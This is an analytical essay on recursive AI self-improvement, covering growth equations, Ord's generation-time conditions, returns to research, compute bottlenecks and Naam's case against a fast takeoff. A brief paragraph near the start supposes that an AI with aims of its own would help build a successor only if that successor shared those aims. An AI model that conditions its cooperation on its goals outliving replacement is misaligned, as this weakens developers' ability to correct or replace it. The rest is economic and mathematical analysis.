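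*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* offers a workable test, which counts a loop as self-improvement if it changes the system that runs it, whether that means the system's weights, scaffold, memory or the part that proposes changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine qualifies, but AlphaEvolve's faster kernel doesn't by itself, because the kernel is a separate program. The kernel becomes part of a larger loop if it helps train a new Gemini model that then runs AlphaEvolve.

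By the same reasoning, a successor only has to take over the work of improving AI and do it better. It doesn't have to be the same individual as the model that built it. Good's argument doesn't require that either, since each of his machines builds another machine. A research laboratory can likewise get better at research over fifty years even if none of its original staff remain.

Where people draw the boundary of the "self" still affects what they can conclude from an experiment. If it includes a whole company, Intel was improving itself decades ago when it used computers to design processors, and it is unsurprising that no intelligence explosion followed. None of the four experiments in the table improved the "self" if that means only the model. A more informative question is which parts propose and judge the changes, and whether those parts get better.

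Identity could also matter to the AI. A model with aims of its own would gain nothing directly from being replaced, so it might be more willing to help if it expected its successor to share those aims.

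## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it fade?

The self-improving agents described above ran for a few hundred turns at most, too few to show whether their gains would keep compounding. Several researchers have used equations to work out what would happen over a longer run. The simplest equation comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 6* gives it,

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty.

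Bostrom defines the rate at which a system gets smarter as "optimization power", the effort that goes into making it smarter, divided by "recalcitrance", how hard it is to make it smarter. The equation is true by definition. People disagree about how effort and difficulty change as the system improves.

At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the system. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the system starts to do most of this work itself. Before then, the feedback is weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast.

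Bostrom expected the difficulty of improving AI to stay steady or fall once AI reached human level, partly because an AI could quickly absorb what people had written and its owners could buy it more hardware. He concluded that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades. A commenter on the post objected that developers would exploit such easy gains well before human level. The commenter was right about reading, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do useful research.

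So the case for a fast transition rests mainly on effort, and more effort doesn't always bring faster progress. The post *Superintelligence 6* finds surprisingly little relationship between public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, and several measures of how well the technology worked. This is only one example, but it was chosen before the data were examined.

### One equation with three outcomes

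Let A be an AI's capability, and suppose that effort and difficulty each change by a fixed factor whenever A doubles. Bostrom's equation then becomes

dA/dt = kA^p.

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how much the speed depends on capability. When A doubles, the speed changes by a factor of 2^p. If effort doubles along with A and difficulty stays the same, the speed doubles, so p = 1. If difficulty also rises by 15%, the speed increases only by a factor of 1.74, so p = 0.8.

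Going from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of going from 1 to 2, at 2^p times the speed. The second doubling therefore takes

2 / 2^p = 2^(1−p)

times as long as the first, and the same factor applies to every later doubling. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 15% longer | the same | 13% shorter |
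| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| Time to grow 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Time to grow a million-fold (20 doublings) | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
| Time to grow a billion-fold (30 doublings) | 424 years | 30 years | 7.6 years |
| Time for endlessly many doublings | no limit | no limit | 7.7 years |

The last figure comes from adding up the doublings at p = 1.2:

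1 + 0.8706 + 0.8706² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 7.7 years.

Mathematicians say that such a curve has a singularity, a point in time at which the quantity becomes infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that any exponent above 1 produces one. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and, with A = 1 at the start and k = 1, got the solution

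A(t) = (n / (n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n. The singularity can be a long way off, though. If the first doubling takes a year, it arrives after two years at p = 2 but only after about 145 years at p = 1.01.

At p = 0.8, growth keeps slowing but never stops. Progress would fade more completely if each gain took exponentially more work. Yudkowsky calls this position the "intelligence fizzle", though he doesn't endorse it. On this view, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log w. In base-10 logarithms, a million units of work bring a gain of 6. If the AI adds those 6 units to the original million and tries again, the gain is 6.000003.

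Some economists have rejected equations with p above 1 because they predict infinite knowledge, which is impossible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, replied that a model doesn't have to hold forever to be useful. Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinite forces in some situations, which only shows where the theory stops applying. Similarly, the equation with p = 1.2 could hold through a million-fold improvement even if it fails beyond that.

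### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A reduces its growth rate by 24%.

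With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. AI changes the result because better technology then also means more researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains how. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, the amount of research it can do with a given amount of compute. If the total compute is C, the AI workforce is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

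dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, this is the earlier equation with

p = 1 + λ − β.

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, p is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 1.52 times as fast. But new ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies that speed by 0.76, so growth is 1.15 times as fast overall. If β is 0.8 instead, p is 0.8 and progress slows down.

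Ord writes r for this exponent, but Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use r for the returns to research. In this model the returns are λ/β, which is 1.5 in the first example and 0.75 in the second. The returns differ from p, but both are always on the same side of 1.

Ord points out that this models efficiency, not intelligence. Each AI researcher stays about as good as a human one, and a higher A only means that the same chips can do the work of more researchers. A laboratory that started with 1,000 AI researchers would have about a million after ten doublings, but none would be any cleverer. This could produce a collective superintelligence but not a quality one. Ord thinks the model may still be useful as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter. Good's argument was about this second kind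 of improvement, which Ord says nobody has properly modelled yet.

### Faster computers in the loop

The speed route can feed into the self-improvement loop. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI takes over the research behind this. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and

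2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which the speed is infinite. Halving the time with each doubling corresponds to p = 2.

This argument usually goes by the name of the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, but the equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describe how many AI researchers people can afford, not how fast each one thinks. He let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI, with c = 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

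dc/dt = Rx and (dx/dt)/x = 0.173c.

In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. In the second, the price of computing halves every four years when c = 1, and every two years once AI has doubled the size of the community. Solomonoff set R = 1 for a budget that could buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The community then becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

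Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. A community 100 times as large still seemed very likely to him within the 11 years, and he compared the result to a century of inventions arriving in one year. But he assumed that twice as many researchers would always cut the price of computing twice as fast. In Jones's terms, this means that researchers don't duplicate effort (λ = 1) and ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), which doesn't fit the history of chips that Thorstad cites.

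Moravec looked at how far he could weaken such assumptions. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and that knowledge is used to make them faster. If every discovery multiplies their speed, there is a singularity. Moravec thought this too optimistic, because discoveries often make earlier ones obsolete. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if speed rises with the square of knowledge, there is again a singularity. He suggested that this could happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

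In 2003 he found a case in between. The equation

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

has the solution x = e^(e^t − 1), where log is the natural logarithm. Starting from 1, x reaches 5.6 at t = 1, 595 at t = 2 and 194 million at t = 3. It outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred equations of this kind. According to Sandberg, he argued that the value of a network to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size, so the total value grows as the number of users times that logarithm. He also found it unlikely that a finite world could contain infinite information.

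### How long one turn takes

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI could benefit from each discovery immediately. In practice, improvement comes in generations, because someone has to design, train and test each successor before it can contribute. Ord's main result is that the generation time, meaning how long each generation takes, determines whether a singularity is possible.

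Suppose each turn adds A² to A and takes six months. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in two and a half years. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time measured in turns, A becomes infinite at the end of the first turn. With a fixed generation time, however, only finitely many turns can happen before any given date, so A stays finite no matter how large the gains are.

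Ord proves that A has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains in A add up to infinity. This rules out cases like the earlier series of machines that never passed a score of 122.

If the first turn takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the turns together take two years, and the Zeno condition holds. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to meet the condition. The first million take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit.

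Neither condition can make up for the other, as Ord shows with two extreme loops. In one, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, the fourth turn ends after about two years and leaves A with 620 digits, but the loop never reaches a singularity. In the other, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity after about 101 years, but roughly half a year before then, A has risen by only about 500. Knowing whether a curve has a singularity is therefore very little help in predicting how fast an AI would improve over any period people care about.

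Generation time is also different from doubling time. A turn that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If the gains keep growing, the doubling time can shrink toward zero while the generation time stays the same, without producing a singularity.

Even when growth is only exponential, generation time makes a large difference. Fermi's reactor had a growth factor per generation, k, of 1.0006, so it needed about 1,150 generations of neutrons to double its output. According to Yudkowsky, it doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If it had reached the same k without those delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each generation would have been over 1,000 times shorter.

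### What happens if turns can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or AI could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that each turn doubles A, that the first turn takes one year and each later turn takes 13% less time than the one before, and that no turn can take less than a month. The first 18 turns take 7.1 years and multiply A by 262,144. Without the one-month minimum, A would become infinite less than eight months later. With the minimum, A doubles only seven more times in that time, to about 34 million times its starting value, and keeps growing exponentially, about 4,000-fold a year.

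Changing a scaffold takes far less time than training a new model or making a new chip, and Ord estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. The quick self-improvement loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the feedback loops that improve software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. Even if better software alone were not enough for an explosion, better software and chip technology together might be. The slower loops could therefore keep progress accelerating, despite their longer delays.

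For software, the main delay is training new models. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) estimates that retraining would make a software-only explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. Unless the inputs to the estimate were very extreme, the explosion would last more than ten months with a 100-day first run and more than seven months with a 30-day one. Davidson concludes that progress would still accelerate, because training runs could get shorter too.

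Davidson and Ord don't really contradict each other, since progress can accelerate for a while without rounds of self-improvement ever becoming instantaneous. But a laboratory that makes training twice as efficient can't get the full benefit of both shorter runs and better models. It can train an equally good model in half the time or use the saving to train a better one.

### Ceilings and phases

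Capability itself probably has a ceiling as well. Jones's equation doesn't include one, because under a power law difficulty keeps rising but never becomes infinite. A simple way to add a ceiling K to exponential growth is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

When A is 1% of K, it grows at 99% of the full rate, so the ceiling is hard to notice. The rate falls to half of the full rate when A reaches 50% of K, and to a tenth when A reaches 90%.

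Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- Resources are finite. The solar system has one star, and reaching others would take a long time.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program for the same compute.
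- Training data may lack information that people never wrote down.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it earlier than any of these limits would.

An intelligence explosion could therefore end with an AI much less capable than a perfect reasoner. Explosions that start from different kinds of AI might end at different levels of capability.

Limited data may hinder self-improvement less than it seems. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that improving data now relies on human experts, who could not supply better-than-human examples. It argues that AI would have to produce such data itself, which would slow progress but not stop it, because training by trial and error can already generate superhuman data. The argument is more convincing for areas with a reliable test of success, such as Go and mathematics, than for those without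 one.

If each turn improves A by a constant percentage, Ord expects four phases:

1. People do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and turns get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Turns reach their minimum length. A grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

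The equations with p above 1 could describe the second phase well, even though they would be wrong about the third and fourth.

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time. Their model includes a limit on how good software can get.

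Ord thinks AI could make progress dangerously fast even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, the growth curve would keep the same shape, but every year would bring a decade of progress.

### Why early data cannot settle the question

Suppose that AI capability, A, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. Under dA/dt = kA^p, a rising percentage growth rate has to end in a singularity, where A becomes infinite at a finite time. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about three trillion times its starting value after two years, but it would never become infinite. Three months of data aren't enough to tell whether growth will follow this curve, reach a singularity or soon level off.

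More data would be of limited help, because Ord's two conditions concern all future turns. Slow growth now could speed up later, and fast growth could slow down. Even if p stayed constant forever, a value near 1 would be hard to measure precisely enough to tell which side of 1 it was on. If the first doubling takes one year, 1,000-fold growth takes 10.3 years at p = 0.99 and 9.7 years at p = 1.01. Only the second process has a singularity, but measurements of AI capability are rarely accurate enough to detect a difference that small.

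Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the measure. Suppose an AI makes errors on 4% of tasks of some kind, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per error rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite in the fourth year, although the AI has only reached 100% on one kind of task. Ord has a similar concern about the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation organisation METR that estimates how long a task an AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

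Taking logarithms is less of a problem. It can change whether progress counts as exponential, but if A becomes infinite on a certain date, so does log A.

Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a p below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at whether p is changing and how far generation times can fall, and he suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, recommends measuring the gain from each generation together with the time and resources it took. It points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation quicker, and that checking each new version may take more resources than the last.

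In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he still finds one credible.

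## How quickly do returns diminish, and does computing power run short?

In the growth equations, the outcome depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times AI efficiency doubles each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. If AI does all the research and chips are no constraint, progress accelerates when returns are above 1 and slows when they are below 1.

Economists had studied such returns in other industries long before anyone tried it for AI. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published in 2020. They found that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The number doubled roughly every two years, or about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while an 18-fold rise in research effort is only 4.2 doublings. The returns were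 therefore about

21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5.

Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but the returns stayed far above 1, so rising difficulty alone doesn't show that a self-improvement loop would fade. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply returns of only about a third.

It is also unclear how widely the rising difficulty applies. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs can replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. Research on each product would get harder without the economy as a whole running out of ideas. AI researchers might similarly switch to a new kind of model when the old kind becomes hard to improve.

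### Estimates for AI software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed ways to measure these returns in 2024 and tried them on several kinds of software. The results differed between fields, and the returns for the chess program Stockfish were somewhat below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude from this work that returns above 1 are possible, but they call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

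Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast software improves in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers grows. If efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles, for example, the returns are log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. They found that software probably improves faster than the workforce grows, which puts the returns above 1. Davidson and Houlden's (2025) model uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 58% of the distribution lies above 1.

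Counting only researchers probably makes the returns look too high, because laboratories also bought far more chips during those years, and some of the progress must have come from the extra experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore count compute as well as staff, and weight each by its share of spending. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year. They also take efficiency to have tripled each year, so the returns are

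log 3 / log 3 = 1,

which is exactly on the borderline.

This result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast AI software improves, and the table shows what each would imply if research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
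| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of AI software | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of AI software | 2.1 |

The two estimates that cover all of AI software are more relevant, and both give returns above 1. But their figures for yearly progress differ by a factor of almost three, and since 2024 laboratories have published little about the compute behind their models.

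According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in November 2026 that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but the example of chips shows that it doesn't rule one out.

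### Why researchers may not replace chips

All of these estimates would matter much less if laboratories ran short of compute. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* expects automation to add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. But their ideas would still need testing, usually by training a model, and the extra researchers would not increase the number of chips available for that.

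How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi company can't replace drivers with more cars, so its elasticity is zero. The elasticity is high for a farmer who can clear a field with either ten labourers or one machine. Economists estimate the elasticity from how buyers respond to prices. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, and firms then use 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2.

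The table shows what happens to useful research effort if a laboratory adds AI researchers but no chips. It assumes economists' standard formula for this, with researchers and chips equally important at the start.

| Elasticity | 100 times as many researchers | A million times as many | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
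| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, much as Amdahl's formula limits the total speedup when thinking can't speed up part of the work. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software-only explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research went on. They consider this implausible, because in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves. But the ceiling can be high enough to allow a very large burst of progress, even if it eventually fades. At an elasticity of 0.9, a laboratory could still increase its research effort by a factor of hundreds before reaching the ceiling.

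At an elasticity of exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but only the researchers' share of the work counts towards the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers' share of the work is also a third, returns of 1.2 fall to 0.4, and the loop fades.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They compared research compute per employee with wages and the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers and compute seemed good substitutes.

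But the largest models also grew during this period. If researchers have to test ideas on models of nearly the largest size, a laboratory needs more compute each year to run the same number of useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of these near-frontier experiments instead of the amount of compute, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

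The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper and wages double, so staff cost 20 times as much relative to compute. If a laboratory ends up with 100 times as much research compute per employee, this shift towards compute implies an elasticity of about 1.5. But suppose its largest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train. Each near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to staff, yet the laboratory still runs the same number per employee. It has not replaced any experiments with staff, so the elasticity is zero.

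Neither estimate is very reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong.

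The assumed ratio also conflicts with an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The higher estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value that separates the two outcomes, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

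### Getting more from the same chips

One reply to the compute objection is that AI researchers could run smaller experiments. If they could predict how an idea would work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support 1,000 times as many tests. Laboratories already do some of this. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests to stay ahead of the bottleneck, because a single improvement raises the number of experiments only once.

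Small tests can also be misleading. The estimates of 1.5 and 2.5 in the table of returns come from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Some ideas evidently work much better at large scale, so a small test could miss them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the amount of training compute, and suppose that capability is

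min(A, T) × T.

With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the laboratory gets more compute. Real algorithms presumably depend less on scale than this, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have favoured ideas for large models because compute was growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for other ideas.

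AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, researchers who raised that to one in five would make four times as much progress with the same chips. Even if they never chose a failing experiment, they would make only 20 times as much. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives some reason to think that good ideas are within reach. Its chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* notes that some of the biggest breakthroughs of the past decade were very simple, such as adding a layer's input to its output or fixing a bug, though it is easier to recognise these as good ideas afterwards.

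More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on models as good as last year's. Whitfill and Wu object that this doesn't help if the tests have to keep up with the best models, because those models improve by the same factor. Greater efficiency does help with ideas that researchers can test on a model of fixed quality, such as a faster kernel, but these gains are often limited. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

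These replies make a large burst of progress more plausible, even if compute eventually limits it. They don't show that progress at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could accelerate for long.

### The slower loops through chips and power

The supply of computing power could grow, since AI could help design better chips and pay for more of them. Past chip research had returns of about 5, higher than almost any estimate for AI software, so the main weakness of this feedback loop is its delays. But much of the past progress also depended on increasingly expensive factories, which research alone would not provide.

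*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that help one another, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if none does alone. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years, which suggests that a little automation outside software could matter a great deal.

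AI's own earnings could start the economic loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does an office worker's job. If it earned $20 an hour, it could cover the running costs of nine more. That profit would be a strong incentive to build chip factories, but competition between millions of AI workers might shrink it, as Hanson expects for ems.

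New chips also take time to make and need electricity. At the rate NVIDIA was shipping Rubin GPUs in December 2026, a million more would take about 14 months. They would use about 2.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. Local opposition can cause further delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

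The world's total supply of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, but this can't continue for long if spending has to rise nearly as fast. If the industry's spending started at 0.5% of the world's economic output and tripled every year, it would exceed the entire output by the fifth year. After that, compute could grow only as chips became cheaper or the economy grew.

### Naam's case against a fast takeoff

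In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argues that the whole self-improvement loop is still far too weak to sustain itself, and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly compared with other technologies, but doesn't expect a sudden jump to superintelligence soon.

Naam draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. On past data, a gain of about 15% in AI efficiency raises the index by one point. Suppose an extra point makes research x% more productive. With returns of 1, this eventually raises efficiency by x%, which is worth x/15 of another point. The loop therefore sustains itself only if x is at least 15.

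To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues use two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. The loop would then have about 60% of the strength it needs.

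That is much closer to the threshold than Naam's estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues think a factor of four is very likely too high. The factor also applies only to people's work, and research depends on compute too. If people's work makes up a third of research, making them four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to reach the threshold. If staff are only twice as productive, it would have to be about ten times stronger. So Naam's range is reasonable on these assumptions.

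In Smith's summary, Naam also argues that AI can still automate only short parts of the research process, that diminishing returns should make each gain in capability speed up research by less, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam's last argument, that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating, is now the weakest, because METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic.

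The best answer to Naam is that the loop's strength can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be rising, and an average over 16 points could hide this. Suppose Claude made staff 1.3 times as productive over the first eight points and raised that to 4 times over the next eight. The gain over the second eight would be 15% per point, enough to reach the threshold if research depended only on staff. The threshold also depends on the assumed returns. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%.

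In an essay that Smith quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect a sudden rise. He notes that models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours in 2026. He argues that AI research shares the features that allowed this, because a program can check many of the results and AI can practise thousands of times.

The comparison works well for writing kernels and fixing bugs, but less well for ideas that take a large training run to test. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also accepts that current models have a serious weakness, because their lack of basic learning abilities makes them less productive, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

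Research tasks that only people can do could also slow AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks in AI research as complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for too little of another. More efficient AI provides more labour for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only people can do. A laboratory with a million AI programmers might therefore still have to wait for a few people to decide which projects are worthwhile. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would add to the delay.

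Naam is probably right that the loop was too weak to sustain itself in September 2026. His argument is less convincing as a forecast for the next few years, because a fivefold gap could close quickly if AI took over most of the remaining research tasks.

### Why the data are so thin

The companies that could answer these questions publish few of the figures needed. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research. This amount may be changing very quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Employee counts also often don't separate researchers from sales staff.

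Even with complete accounts, it would be hard to tell whether staff, compute or model size produced the progress, because all three grew together. A laboratory could separate their effects by giving some randomly chosen teams more researchers and others more compute, then comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest making it cheaper by using AI systems as the researchers instead of people.

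An even easier method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with double the staff, double the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone would add almost nothing, but doubling both would add much more, compute is already a bottleneck. However, the managers would be guessing, and only about a modest change. A laboratory could benefit greatly from twice as many researchers and still run out of worthwhile experiments long before it had a thousand times as many.

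## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The claim that AI is already improving itself can mean three different things:

- AI does much of the work of developing AI.
- AI makes progress in AI faster than it would otherwise be.
- AI designs and trains its own successor without people.

Whether AI does much of the development work, whether it speeds up progress, and whether it can build a successor alone are separate questions that need different evidence. A laboratory could hand all its programming to AI and still not get better models any sooner, for example if it spent most of its time waiting for chips. It could also double its pace while people still made every important decision. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence that AI does much of the work, and fairly good but disputed evidence that it speeds up progress. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its AI can build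 a successor alone.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

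Some of the extra code does jobs that people would never have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

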